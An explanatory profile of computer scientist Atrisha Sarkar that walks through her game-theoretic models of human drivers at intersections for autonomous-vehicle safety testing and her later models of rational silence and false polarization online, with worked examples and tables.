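# Atrisha Sarkar's career and research, from self-driving cars to norm-learning AI

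## Career and the game theory behind the work

Atrisha Sarkar is a computer scientist and assistant professor in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Western University in London, Ontario. She studies situations in which people and automated systems must each guess what the others will do. Her early work looked at self-driving cars meeting human drivers at intersections. Her later work includes people deciding whether to voice an opinion online and software agents working out what a group will tolerate. In her Rotman Institute of Philosophy profile, she describes the common thread as humans and artificial agents "interacting under conflicting incentives". Her main tool is game theory, the mathematics of such situations, and especially its behavioural branch, which starts from how people actually choose.

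### From IBM to Western

Sarkar received a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from the Vellore Institute of Technology in India in 2006, according to *Atrisha Sarkar*, a University of Waterloo page from her student years. Before graduate school she spent eight years in industry, most of them at IBM Software Labs in India, according to *About me*, the front page of her personal website. That fits with her taking her first graduate courses at Waterloo, in Ontario, in the fall of 2014. She took Human-in-the-Loop Systems that fall and Human Aspects of Software Engineering that winter, so she was studying people as parts of technical systems before she worked on cars. She received a master's degree in computer science (Waterloo's M.Math) in 2016 and stayed for a doctorate.

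Her supervisor was Krzysztof Czarnecki, a professor of electrical and computer engineering whose GSD lab worked on software development. Her first paper there, *Cost-Efficient Sampling for Performance Prediction of Configurable Systems* (2015), written with Jianmei Guo, Norbert Siegmund, Sven Apel and Czarnecki, deals with programs that users can set up in many different ways. Suppose a database has 20 options, each either on or off. That gives 2^20 combinations, a little over a million, and measuring the speed of them all at one minute per test would take about two years. Engineers usually measure a small sample instead, fit a statistical model to it and use the model to predict the rest. Testing the options one at a time and adding up their effects isn't enough, because options interact. Compression and encryption, for example, may each be fast alone but slow together. More measurements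 generally improve the prediction, but each one takes machine time, so the hard part is choosing which configurations to measure and when to stop.

The entry *Atrisha Sarkar* in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists software engineering papers through 2019. A longer study of the same prediction problem, with Guo as first author, came out in 2018. Two more papers came out in 2019, one on Clafer, a language for modelling software, and one on how examples help people understand such models. By then Sarkar had already moved to driving. She published her first paper on traffic, about predicting the paths of road users at urban intersections, in 2017. A 2018 preprint, which she wrote alone, is on a different subject. It relates reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to the ideas of the philosopher Robert Brandom.

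She also contributed to Autonomoose, one of Canada's first self-driving cars, as the Ivey Business Journal's *Atrisha Sarkar* notes. At Waterloo, she worked on behavioural planning and decision making for urban autonomous vehicles. In her doctoral thesis, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, Sarkar (2022) explains where behavioural planning fits in the software of a typical self-driving car. A mission planner picks the route. A behaviour planner breaks the route into manoeuvres, such as yielding, turning or changing lanes, and a trajectory planner works out the exact path and speed. The behaviour planner needs some prediction of what other road users will do, and the thesis is about how human drivers decide what to do.

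Sarkar defended her thesis on 2 August 2022, according to the University of Waterloo's public notice of the defence, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving* (2022). James R. Wright of the University of Alberta was the external examiner. Kate Larson and Joanne Atlee, professors of computer science at Waterloo, were the internal members of the committee, and Derek Rayside joined from engineering. Larson had also collaborated on the research behind two of the chapters. In the acknowledgements, Sarkar calls the topic "relatively new to me" and credits Larson's knowledge of game theory with helping her frame the research questions. She also thanks Guo, from her software engineering years, for teaching her how to conduct research and write a paper. Sarkar submitted the final text on 9 September.

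That same month she was due to begin a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. She worked with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who was the institute's first director. Sarkar was also affiliated with the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research. Her research shifted from drivers to public opinion and social norms.

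The fellowship lasted two years, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New cohort of SRI faculty affiliates and postdocs announced for 2025*. That notice, from January 2025, is also the best evidence for when she moved to Western, because it lists her as an "incoming" assistant professor. No public profile gives her exact start date, and her outdated personal website still lists the Toronto fellowship as her current post. By April 2026 she was leading a funded project on the cybersecurity of semi-autonomous cars, as Western University (2026) reported.

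At Western University, Sarkar heads the Humans and Autonomous Agents Lab. According to her staff profile, *Atrisha Sarkar*, she is also a faculty member of Western's Rotman Institute of Philosophy and a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, where she was previously a fellow.

### A left turn as a game

In game theory, a game is a model of a situation in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. The modeller has to state who the players are, what each can do, how much each likes every possible outcome, and what the players know about each other.

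A car is waiting to turn left across traffic at an intersection without a turn arrow, while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The turning driver can go or wait. The oncoming driver can keep their speed or yield. They choose at the same moment and can't talk to each other. Each cell below shows how good the outcome is, first for the turning driver and then for the oncoming driver. The numbers are invented for illustration.

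| | Oncoming driver keeps speed | Oncoming driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Turning driver goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Turning driver waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the turning driver goes and the other keeps their speed, they crash and both lose 10. If one gives way, the driver who passes first gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both give way, they both wait and gain nothing.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing their own choice alone. (Economists call it a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.) To find the equilibria here, go through the cells and ask whether either driver would want to switch:

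- **Go and yield (2, 1).** If the turning driver switches to waiting, their result falls from 2 to 0. If the oncoming driver switches to keeping speed, theirs falls from 1 to −10. Neither wants to switch, so this is an equilibrium.
- **Wait and keep (1, 2).** The turning driver would fall from 1 to −10 by going, and the oncoming driver from 2 to 0 by yielding. This is an equilibrium too.
- **Go and keep (−10, −10).** Either driver would do better by giving way.
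- **Wait and yield (0, 0).** Either driver would do better by moving, provided the other stays put.

So there are two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice, and both get the two cars through the intersection safely. But the drivers disagree about which is better. The turning driver prefers the first, where they go and get 2 instead of 1. The oncoming driver prefers the second for the same reason, and in that one they keep their speed. If each driver acts on the equilibrium they prefer, the cars crash.

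Each driver has picked the best response to what they expected the other to do, but both expectations were wrong. Choosing one equilibrium when a game has several is the problem of equilibrium selection. The definition of equilibrium can't be used to choose between them, since both equilibria here satisfy it.

Let q be the probability, in the turning driver's estimate, that the oncoming driver keeps their speed. Going is then worth −10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 12q to the turning driver on average, while waiting is worth q. Going is better only when q is below 2/13, or about 15 percent. The same calculation applies to the oncoming driver, so two drivers who reason this way will crash only if each is at least about 85 percent sure that the other will give way.

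The same number gives a third equilibrium, in which the drivers choose at random. If each takes the bold option (go for one, keep for the other) with probability 2/13, neither can do better by changing. This is a poor solution because the cars crash about 2.4 percent of the time and both drivers hold back about 72 percent of the time. Each driver's average payoff is 0.15, while even the driver who passes second gets 1 in either of the other two equilibria.

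The number of equilibria also depends on what the drivers want. If a nervous turning driver dislikes crossing in front of another car so much that "go and yield" is worth −1 to them, they wait whatever the other driver does, and the only equilibrium left is "wait and keep". Sarkar draws the same contrast in her thesis with her own left-turn example, which has one equilibrium under one set of preferences and two under another, although the two situations look identical from the outside.

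An automated car can misjudge a human driver in two ways. It may mistake a bold driver for a nervous one and so model the wrong game, or it may model the payoffs correctly but expect the wrong equilibrium. In her profile at the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, Sarkar identifies both errors as a safety risk when self-driving cars reason strategically about human drivers, and adds that similar problems can arise in today's driver assistance systems.

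Most left turns go smoothly because a traffic rule requires the turning car to give way. The rule selects wait and keep only if both drivers rely on it and expect each other to do so. Suppose the turning driver knows the rule and intends to wait, but lets the car creep forward. The oncoming driver wonders whether the other has seen them and slows down to be safe. The turning driver takes this for an invitation and goes, just as the oncoming driver decides that the other car is waiting after all and speeds up again. Both drivers knew the rule, but it wasn't common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

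Standard game theory usually assumes that the available actions and payoffs are common knowledge, and often that every player's rationality is too. That is a strong assumption about strangers who see each other for a few seconds on the road. Even if it held, it would not rule out any outcome in the left-turn game, including a crash, because every action is the best response to something the other driver might rationally do. The drivers would also need to know which equilibrium they are both following.

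The remaining assumption is that drivers work all this out. Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited information, foresight or reasoning. A driver who misjudges the speed of an oncoming car has limited information, while one who never considers the other driver's point of view is limited in reasoning. In the thesis, Sarkar distinguishes two kinds of departure from perfect optimization. In suboptimal reasoning, a person under pressure skips the deliberation that would lead to an equilibrium. In suboptimal response, the person reads the other driver correctly but doesn't choose the best available action.

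Sarkar discusses two simple rules that let a driver skip the deliberation. A driver who follows "maxmax" picks the action with the highest best-case payoff. For the turning driver that means going (2 against 1), and for the oncoming driver it means keeping speed (also 2 against 1), so two maxmax drivers crash. A driver who follows "maxmin" picks the action with the highest worst-case payoff. The turning driver waits, because the worst case is −10 for going and 0 for waiting. The oncoming driver yields by the same logic, so two maxmin drivers get stuck.

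If a maxmax driver is turning left and a maxmin driver is oncoming, the first goes and the second yields. Their actions form an equilibrium, although neither has considered what the other might be thinking. An observer would see a well-coordinated turn and could not tell whether the drivers had reasoned strategically or followed crude rules that happened to match. This makes it hard to learn from traffic recordings how people decide. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, listed both the common knowledge assumption and the modelling of bounded rationality among the questions that game theoretic work on autonomous driving had left open.

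## Doctoral research on how human drivers decide, 2017–2023

### Why testing a self-driving car requires a model of people

Road tests alone can't show that a self-driving car is safe. Crashes are so rare that the car would have to cover a prohibitive distance to produce meaningful statistics, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) argued in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. Developers therefore also test in simulation, where they have to simulate other drivers too. If those drivers always give way, the car will pass tests that it would fail in real traffic. Replaying recorded traffic doesn't solve this, because a recorded driver can't react when the test car does something new.

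In her thesis, Sarkar describes three uses for a model of human drivers. It can predict what a nearby driver will do next, describe a population (for instance, the share of drivers who make risky lane changes), or generate behaviour that no one has recorded, such as traffic full of unusually aggressive drivers. The thesis contributes methods for building game models from recordings of ordinary traffic and two ways of using those models in safety tests. It also contributes the Waterloo Multi-Agent Traffic Dataset, which Sarkar built with lab colleagues. The dataset covers an intersection, a roundabout and a crosswalk.

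A driver recorded turning in front of an oncoming car may care little about safety, may expect the other driver to brake, or may have misjudged the gap. Sarkar separates these possibilities by splitting a driver model into the state of the traffic, the driver's preferences, their way of reasoning and their errors. She warns that a modeller who has the preferences wrong can still make the model fit by assuming that drivers make many mistakes.

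### Manoeuvres and trajectories

In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020) compared how well different models of drivers' reasoning matched real traffic. They presented the work at the AI conference AAAI in 2021. Their hierarchical game splits each decision into two levels, much as a self-driving car's planning software does, with the manoeuvre at the upper level and the trajectory (path and speed) at the lower.

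Each driver in the left-turn game has two possible manoeuvres, which makes four combinations. For each combination, the model first calculates which trajectories the drivers would choose and how good the result would be for each of them. Those values fill the four cells of the manoeuvre table, which the model then solves. The model therefore calculates the payoffs from distances and speeds, after the modeller has decided how much each goal matters.

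Sarkar and Czarnecki assumed that people can reason strategically about a few manoeuvres but not about infinitely many trajectories. At the lower level, the drivers in their model therefore use maxmax (best possible case) or maxmin (best worst case). They imagine only a sample of what others might do. In the simplest version, they picture one typical trajectory per manoeuvre. "Bounds sampling" adds the extremes, and a third version adds random variations around the typical trajectory.

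At the upper level, the study compared three families of models:

- Drivers use maxmax or maxmin there too.
- Some drivers do that, and the rest choose the best response to them.
- Drivers follow a Nash equilibrium in which each makes a definite choice.

Combined with the lower-level options, these made 25 models. All of them allow for errors, and errors that lose more payoff are rarer. In the basic version of this rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λu), where u is its payoff and λ measures the driver's precision. At λ = 0, every action is equally likely. In the left-turn example, going is 11 points worse than waiting if the oncoming driver keeps their speed. With λ at 0.5, the turning driver then goes by mistake about 0.4 percent of the time. If the oncoming driver yields, waiting is only 2 points worse than going, and the turning driver wrongly waits 27 percent of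 the time.

The data came from a drone above a busy Waterloo intersection at midday and covered 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. Each second, the researchers set up a new game around every turning vehicle, and each game covered the next five seconds. They analysed 12,526 games in all.

The equilibrium models with bounds sampling fitted best. They scored −267.56 with maxmin trajectories and −263.96 with maxmax on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity and on which lower is better. People often depart from Nash equilibrium in experiments, so this result was not guaranteed. But with only one typical trajectory per manoeuvre, the equilibrium model predicted unseen decisions worse than any of the other 24. Sarkar and Czarnecki concluded that a car without the computing power to consider more trajectories would be better off with one of the simpler model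 families.

No model was best in every traffic situation, and precision varied more between situations than between models. For example, drivers came closer to the models' solutions in the middle of a right turn or when the light was amber or red. For aggressive trajectories, a plain maxmax model did best on average. Sarkar later extended the comparison to thirty models in the thesis.

### Drivers who respond to each other over time

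The hierarchical model starts afresh every second, while real drivers watch each other and adjust. Sarkar and colleagues addressed this with a "generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy", which they presented at AAAI in 2022. A cognitive hierarchy is a model in which people reason to different depths, each level responding to those who reason less deeply. Level-0 drivers don't consider the other person's reasoning at all. Level-1 drivers respond to level 0, level-2 drivers respond to level 1, and so on. If level-0 drivers use maxmax, the left-turn game works out like this:

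| Level | Turning driver | Oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes | Keeps speed |
| 1 | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Goes | Keeps speed |

Two level-1 drivers hold back, and two level-2 drivers crash. A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver get through safely because the level-2 driver has correctly guessed how the other thinks. These outcomes also depend on how level-0 drivers behave. If they use maxmin instead, they wait or yield, and every entry in the table flips.

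Sarkar identifies two problems with using such a hierarchy over several seconds. The first is model instability. People who start with a crude rule have no reason to stick to it as the situation changes. A maxmax driver who begins a turn and then sees the oncoming car speeding up is unlikely to continue. The second is model uncertainty. Drivers may reason in many ways, and another driver or a self-driving car doesn't know which one they are using.

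To deal with instability, the researchers replaced the crude rules with two automata, simple machines that switch between waiting and proceeding. Each driver has a safety aspiration level between −1 and 1, which represents the degree of safety they are comfortable with. An accommodating driver waits as long as some way of waiting is safe enough for them, and otherwise proceeds. A non-accommodating driver proceeds as long as that is safe enough, and otherwise waits. Drivers can change from one automaton to the other, perhaps out of impatience, but the model doesn't explain when they will, so at this level it partly describes behaviour rather than fully predicting it.

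A level-1 driver watches another driver and narrows down what their aspiration level could be. If a non-accommodating driver waits when the safest way of proceeding scores −0.2, then proceeds when it scores 0.3, their aspiration level must be at least −0.2 and below 0.3. The level-1 driver does the same calculation for the accommodating automaton and responds to the behaviour that remains possible.

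The hierarchy also includes two equilibrium models for drivers who settle for "good enough". In one, drivers accept actions near the equilibrium that are safe enough for them, and in the other, they accept different trajectories within the equilibrium manoeuvre. The researchers added a "robust" layer for self-driving cars to handle uncertainty about how people reason. A robust planner considers every combination of reasoning model and aspiration level consistent with its observations, and picks the action that does best against the least favourable of them.

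The team tested the models on 1,678 left and right turns, 1,414 from the Waterloo intersection and 264 from inD, a German dataset. Each game lasted six seconds, with a decision every two seconds. The table gives the percentage of games in which each model could match what the drivers did. The baseline is the quantal level-k model, an existing approach in research on self-driving cars, shown with the better of its two precision settings.

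| Model | Waterloo, left | Waterloo, right | Germany, left | Germany, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmax | 33 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| Accommodating automaton | 82 | 91 | 92 | 82 |
| Non-accommodating automaton | 18 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| Quantal level-k | 34 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| Level 1, responding to automata | 55 | 65 | 51 | 53 |
| Equilibrium, safe enough | 69 | 90 | 70 | 53 |
| Equilibrium, same manoeuvre | 30 | 45 | 22 | 27 |
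| Robust | 56 | 67 | 52 | 53 |

Together, the two automata account for every game, but almost any driver behavior would have matched one of them. One is biased toward waiting and the other toward proceeding, and a match counted if any aspiration level reproduced the driver's actions. The accommodating automaton also does well simply because turning drivers usually give way.

The "safe enough" equilibrium scores higher than the level-1 model in three of the four columns, but only on the assumption that drivers' average aspiration levels are between −0.84 and −0.94, close to the minimum. The researchers preferred the level-1 model because they expected typical drivers to be more moderate, though they hadn't measured how aspiration levels are distributed.

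They also simulated three common crash situations: a left turn as the light goes yellow, a late merge before an intersection, and a car pulling out of a parking spot. The robust and level-1 models had the highest average success rates. Crashes happened only in the merge, in 5.3 percent of runs with the robust model, 5.2 percent with the level-1 model, 2.6 percent with quantal level-k, and 2.2 and 0.7 percent with the two equilibrium models.

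The equilibrium models had an advantage because their drivers knew each other's aspiration levels. That doesn't explain the lower figure for quantal level-k, whose drivers were more cautious because they always expected maxmax behaviour. Sarkar concludes in the thesis that a robust model is an appropriate choice for a planner, but the merge results are a reason for caution, since a model that completes more manoeuvres isn't necessarily safer.

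### Safety against progress

Sarkar and Czarnecki had fixed their drivers' priorities in advance, giving half the weight to respecting pedestrians' right of way, a quarter to keeping clear of other vehicles and a quarter to making progress. In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) tried to estimate the priorities from behaviour instead.

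The researchers considered two ways a driver might combine safety and progress. In weighted aggregation, the driver multiplies the safety and progress scores by their importance and adds the results. In satisficing, the driver judges an action by its safety score if that score is below a threshold, and by its progress score otherwise. The researchers then looked for weights or thresholds that would make the observed action the best choice.

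One of their examples has a driver waiting to turn right while a car on the other road speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, while turning scores −0.9 and 1. If w is the weight on safety, waiting is at least as good as turning when

0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) ≥ −0.9w + (1 − w),

which means that w is at least 0.39. With satisficing, any threshold from −0.9 upward makes waiting the better choice. A single decision therefore leaves a wide range of possible priorities, even when the modeller knows how the driver reasons.

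The data covered 1,667 games at the intersection, 2,441 at the roundabout and 288 at the crosswalk. The researchers found suitable weights in every game. Satisficing with Nash equilibrium worked in 68 percent of intersection games, 96.9 percent of roundabout games and all crosswalk games. Satisficing with maxmax or maxmin worked in about 57 to 72 percent of games, depending on the location.

The estimated weights mostly clustered near the extremes, as if drivers cared almost entirely about safety or almost entirely about progress. The satisficing thresholds averaged close to zero and varied less with speed. Both patterns may partly reflect how the researchers picked one value from each range. For strategic drivers, they chose the weights that gave the observed action its highest score, which in the right-turn example means putting all the weight on safety. For thresholds, their charts used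 the middle of the range, which in this example runs from −0.9 to 1 and has a midpoint of 0.05. The decision to wait therefore produces an extreme weight and a threshold near zero, whatever the driver was thinking.

In a better test, based on prediction, the team trained a statistical model on 80 percent of the games and tested it on the rest, repeating this over 30 random splits. The model estimated priorities from the place, the driving task, the vehicle's speed and the assumed way of reasoning. The estimated priorities consistently gave more accurate predictions than equal weights, whichever solution concept the researchers used, including level-k reasoning, Nash equilibrium and a leader–follower model. Weighted aggregation did better at the intersection and roundabout, and satisficing did better at the crosswalk, where drivers are more careful. A rule of always waiting for others predicted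 poorly.

### Rare crashes and hidden cars

Dangerous events are rare in a realistic simulation, as they are in a road test, which makes their probability hard to measure. Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 to within 1 percent takes on the order of 10 million random trials. Importance sampling reduces that number by making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. If a behaviour is 500 times as likely in the simulation as on the road, each resulting crash counts as 1/500 of a crash.

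In their 2019 paper, Sarkar and Czarnecki applied this to drivers who cut in ahead of a self-driving car, using cut-in events from a University of Michigan driving dataset. They sorted the drivers into eight categories by whether they tended to favour or neglect each of distance, time to collision and speed. An algorithm first searched for a category likely to cause crashes or near misses, then for the most dangerous settings within it. The method was 33 percent faster than cross-entropy sampling, a standard technique, and on the order of 10,000 times faster than random trials. Engineers can use it to learn how often crashes or near misses occur and which kind of driver causes them, for example one who cuts in fast and close.

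The second application deals with road users who can't see each other. Game-based planners usually assume that everyone knows who is playing. Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki dropped that assumption in *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) by using hypergames, in which the players have different views of the game. Sarkar developed the research idea and the hypergame part, and Maximilian Kahn, a colleague at Waterloo, ran the experiments.

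Suppose a van turns left with a car close behind it, and the van blocks the view between the car's driver and an oncoming driver. In the game the following driver sees, nobody is coming, so going is better than waiting. In the game the oncoming driver sees, no car is turning behind the van, so they keep their speed. The two crash, even though each made the best choice in the game they saw.

At level 0 of a hypergame, everyone sees the same complete situation. At level 1, each driver plays the game they can see. At level 2, a driver also knows that others may see a different game. The researchers placed the self-driving car at this level. To measure the risk, they compared the smallest gap between vehicles if everyone saw everything and if drivers ignored what they couldn't see. If the gap would shrink from eight metres to zero, the hidden view makes the situation dangerous.

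The recordings from the Waterloo intersection contained 1,534 situations with a hidden vehicle, and 2 of them led to a collision in the analysis. Adding artificial vehicles to block the view raised the totals to 105,914 situations and 80 collisions. Of the 80 collisions, 78 involved left turns, and in 69 a driver had followed another vehicle into the turn. On average, the drivers had 1.65 seconds between seeing each other and the impact, slightly more than a typical reaction time of 1.3 to 1.5 seconds.

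The 4,000 percent speed-up that Kahn and colleagues describe refers to the number of collisions found. The gain came from searching many more situations. The share that ended in a collision was slightly lower with the artificial vehicles (0.08 percent) than without them (0.13 percent). The result is still useful for safety testing because engineers get 80 different failures to study instead of 2.

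### From a few intersections to other roads

Most of this work, with the exception of the cut-in study, concerns places where paths cross at a fixed point. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) covers intersections, roundabouts and crosswalks but leaves out lane changes, where the point of conflict moves. Sarkar says in her thesis that she did not examine whether behaviour at fixed conflict points carries over to moving ones.

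Results vary even among intersections. The "safe enough" equilibrium matched 90 percent of right turns in Waterloo but 53 percent in Germany, where there were only 77 to test. The German recordings showed drivers earlier, before the stop line, so the difference may have as much to do with camera placement and road layout as with national habits. Left-turning drivers in Waterloo sometimes crept forward impatiently, which made their behaviour harder to match. The prediction tests in the 2020 and 2023 papers used randomly held-out games from the same datasets, so they show that a model can predict new moments at a familiar place, which is easier than predicting behaviour in a new city.

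Sarkar and Czarnecki also note in their ethics statement that fitted utilities don't reveal a driver's motives. Someone who needs their car to earn a living may value safe driving differently from someone who owns several cars, and disability or access to insurance can also affect how a person drives. A choice that looks like an error under the modeller's utilities may be sensible under the driver's own. Sarkar and colleagues treat their findings on safety and progress as hypotheses and suggest following them up with controlled experiments.

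The main alternative to game theory is to train a machine learning model on large amounts of traffic data to predict what people will do. Sarkar's 2017 paper on path prediction used this approach. In her thesis, she says that learned models could in principle handle any kind of traffic, given enough data. As of 2022, she considered it an open question whether machine learning alone could capture traffic norms and strategic reasoning, and she saw promise in combining it with game theory. An advantage of game models is that an engineer can change one assumption, such as how much risk drivers accept, and see the effect. But the 2020, 2021 and 2023 driver-model papers used other game models and simple rules as baselines, so those comparisons don't show whether game theory predicts drivers' behavior better than a learned model would.

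## Postdoctoral research on silence and polarization online, 2022–2024

An online debate can look more extreme than the people following it because many of them never post. If those with mild opinions keep quiet while those with strong ones post, a reader sees two distant camps and misses everyone in between. In Toronto, Sarkar and Gillian Hadfield worked on a series of game-theoretic models of how this could happen. The final version, *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, came out in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in March 2026, although Sarkar's profile at Western University still lists it as under review.

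"Polarization" can mean actual disagreement, which is the distance between the opinions people privately hold. It can also mean false polarization, in which a population appears more divided than its members' private opinions are. A third meaning is affective polarization, or hostility between groups, and two groups can detest each other even when they disagree only slightly.

In the model, private opinions never change, so any growth in apparent division comes from changes in who speaks. In the usual account of echo chambers, people's opinions instead move apart because they mix with like-minded people. Sarkar and Hadfield cite a large Facebook experiment in which changing the share of like-minded sources in people's feeds had no significant effect on polarization.

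### The 2023 model of speech and silence

Sarkar and Hadfield (2023) began with a simpler model in *Information Stewards and Normative Persuasion in Online Social Systems*, a working paper they presented at an economics conference in Frankfurt. Each person has an opinion o between 0 and 1, and an opinion of 0.5 or higher counts as approval. Speaking is worth o to an approver and 1 − o to a disapprover, while silence is worth a fixed amount s. Each person estimates the probability b that the next user they meet is on their side, and speaks when b times the value of speaking is greater than s.

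If s is 0.3 and everyone believes that 55 percent of people approve, approvers speak if their opinion is above 0.3/0.55, or about 0.55. Disapprovers speak only if 1 − o is above 0.3/0.45, so their opinion must be below 0.33. People with opinions between 0.33 and 0.55 stay silent.

People then update their beliefs from the opinions they see, which come only from those who speak. The researchers simulated 100 people with s at 0.2 and a true approval rate of 55 percent. Populations that initially believed about 70 percent approved drifted further from the truth. Just before the believed rate reaches 1 − s, here 80 percent, only the most extreme disapprovers still speak. Once it reaches that level, even they have no reason to speak.

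An "information steward", such as an influencer or a forum moderator, might prevent this. In the model, a well-meaning steward tries to get as many people as possible to speak by publicly approving or disapproving at a chosen rate. But that rate can differ only so much from what the community already believes. The steward stopped the slide into silence when the allowed difference was 0.2, but not when it was 0.1.

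In *Dynamics of Polarization Under Normative Institutions and Opinion Expression Stewarding* (2024), Sarkar and Hadfield added organizations that benefit from extreme debate, a choice of how harshly to speak, and a recommender system. They kept the steward's reward formula but applied it to "participatory institutions".

### What a person gains by speaking

In the published version, each person meets a random user, who may belong to their in-group (the same side) or their out-group. They choose a rhetorical intensity from 0 to 1. Zero is silence, a low value is a mild statement, and a value near 1 is a threat of violence or something equally extreme. An approver's payoff is

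u = n·o·λ_in·γ^(1−g) + (1 − n)·o·λ_out^g·γ − α·γ

Here γ is the person's own intensity, g is the other user's, and n is the share of people they believe approve. The first term is the gain from speaking to an ally, which λ_in increases because it is above 1. An ally's rhetoric can substitute for the person's own, because as g approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0 and the person gets nearly the full benefit however mildly they speak. The second term is the gain from speaking to an opponent. Because λ_out is below 1, this gain is smaller when the opponent is harsher. The last term is the loss from using rhetoric, including time, stress and any penalty from the platform. For disapprovers, 1 − o replaces o and the two shares swap places.

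Sarkar and Hadfield illustrate the model with λ_in = 2, λ_out = 0.5, α = 0.7 and n = 0.5. The best intensity for an approver is then

γ = [o(1 − g) / (0.7 − 0.5·o·0.5^g)]^(1/g), up to a maximum of 1.

To use this, a person estimates g from their beliefs about other people's opinions. They work out the equilibrium intensity for two people of average opinion strength, then choose their own best response to it. In the simulations, anyone whose best intensity is below 0.3 stays silent.

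For five approvers who believe that the average approver is at 0.6 and the average disapprover at 0.4, the equilibrium intensity is 0.44. If they come to believe that the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the intensity rises to 0.60.

| Approver's opinion | Intensity under the first belief | Intensity under the second belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.24 (silent) |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.29 (silent) |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
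| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

At first all five speak, and their average opinion is 0.71. After the change in belief, only three speak, and their average is 0.80, though nobody's opinion has changed. Anyone who checks the new belief about approvers against what approvers are posting will find that it looks correct.

Sarkar and Hadfield attribute the silence of moderates to rising rhetorical intensity. In this example, the five expect harsher rhetoric, but each responds by toning down their own. The two who drop out would have chosen intensities of 0.24 and 0.29, which could be read as mild remarks on the paper's scale. The result therefore depends partly on counting mild speech as silence.

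The paper's theorem is about a stricter case, in which everyone's intensity is exactly 0. If approvers and disapprovers are equally numerous, this is an equilibrium if and only if average opinion strength (o for approvers, 1 − o for disapprovers) is below

α / (1 + n(λ_in − 1)).

In the proof, one person expects the other to be silent. Speaking then has a payoff of γ × [strength × (1 − n + n·λ_in) − α], so silence is best unless the bracketed term is positive. With the illustrative values, that requires an opinion strength above about 0.47. Opinion strength is never below 0.5, so universal silence can't be an equilibrium with those values.

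Sarkar and Hadfield interpret the theorem as showing that moderates stay silent while people with stronger views speak, but that pattern comes from the best-response formula, in which intensity rises with o, combined with the 0.3 cut-off. They also write that the threshold rises with the share of people a person believes to be on their side, but in the formula it falls. The formula makes more sense, since someone who expects more allies has more to gain from speaking.

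### Viewpoint organizations

Sarkar and Hadfield describe two kinds of viewpoint organization. "Ideological" organizations, such as partisan news outlets, promote one side's opinions and shape people's beliefs about what others think. "Participatory" organizations take no side and want as many people as possible to speak.

Both kinds send signals about what approvers or disapprovers think, for instance by choosing whom to interview. Audiences ignore a signal that is too far from what they already believe. The researchers treated the choice of signals as a Markov decision process, a planning problem in which each signal changes the beliefs audiences hold when they receive the next one, and solved it numerically.

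An ideological organization on the approval side wants the average opinion that approvers express to move toward 1. Its best strategy is to make both sides look extreme. If it estimates that disapprovers average 0.4, it signals about 0.2, and if it estimates that approvers average 0.7, it signals close to 0.9. This silences the mild approvers who were pulling the average down. But it must avoid silencing its strongest supporters too, so if people already think disapprovers are near 0, it signals a milder opinion. A participatory organization distorts opinion the other way, making both sides look more moderate. It signals close to 0.5 when disapprovers average 0.4, and as close as it can get to 0.6 when approvers average 0.8.

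The first simulation had 100 people and 100 rounds, with ten runs for each condition. The researchers drew opinions from two overlapping bell curves centred on 0.4 and 0.6. Participation settled at a high level with a participatory organization, a lower level with no organization, and a much lower level with an ideological one. The ideological organization also caused the most distortion in beliefs about the other side.

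In the simulation, raising the cost of rhetoric, α, from 0.5 to 0.6 made beliefs less accurate. Stricter moderation penalizes everyone equally per unit of rhetoric, so moderates, who gain least from speaking, stop first. In the 2024 version, more lenient moderation under an ideological institution instead led to more extreme beliefs about the other side, because more moderates spoke and the institution compensated by exaggerating more. The two versions use different payoff rules and settings, so a platform can't use this model to predict in which direction stricter moderation would shift beliefs.

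### What the recommender system adds

In the second simulation, people start with different beliefs, and a platform chooses whose signals they see. For each user, its recommender picks either a participatory organization or an ideological one on the user's own side. It scores 1 if the user speaks and 0 otherwise. The recommender is a bandit algorithm, which tries the options and increasingly picks the ones that have scored higher. Users who speak join the recommended organization's community and update their beliefs from what other members post. In an ideological community, all the posts come from one side.

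The averages for approvers, measured in the second half of the simulation, were:

| Group | Own opinion | Belief about disapprovers | Belief about approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory community | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Ideological community | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Silent | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Sarkar and Hadfield compare these with true averages of 0.4 and 0.6, but those are the centres of the bell curves. The curves are wide, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average is closer to 0.67 among people at 0.5 or above and about 0.33 among the rest. Members of the ideological community therefore have only slightly stronger opinions than approvers in general. Their beliefs about disapprovers are much further off. Members of the participatory community think their own side is more moderate than it is. The silent approvers are barely on the approval side, and they believe both sides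 are far more extreme than they really are. Neither kind of recommended content gets them to speak.

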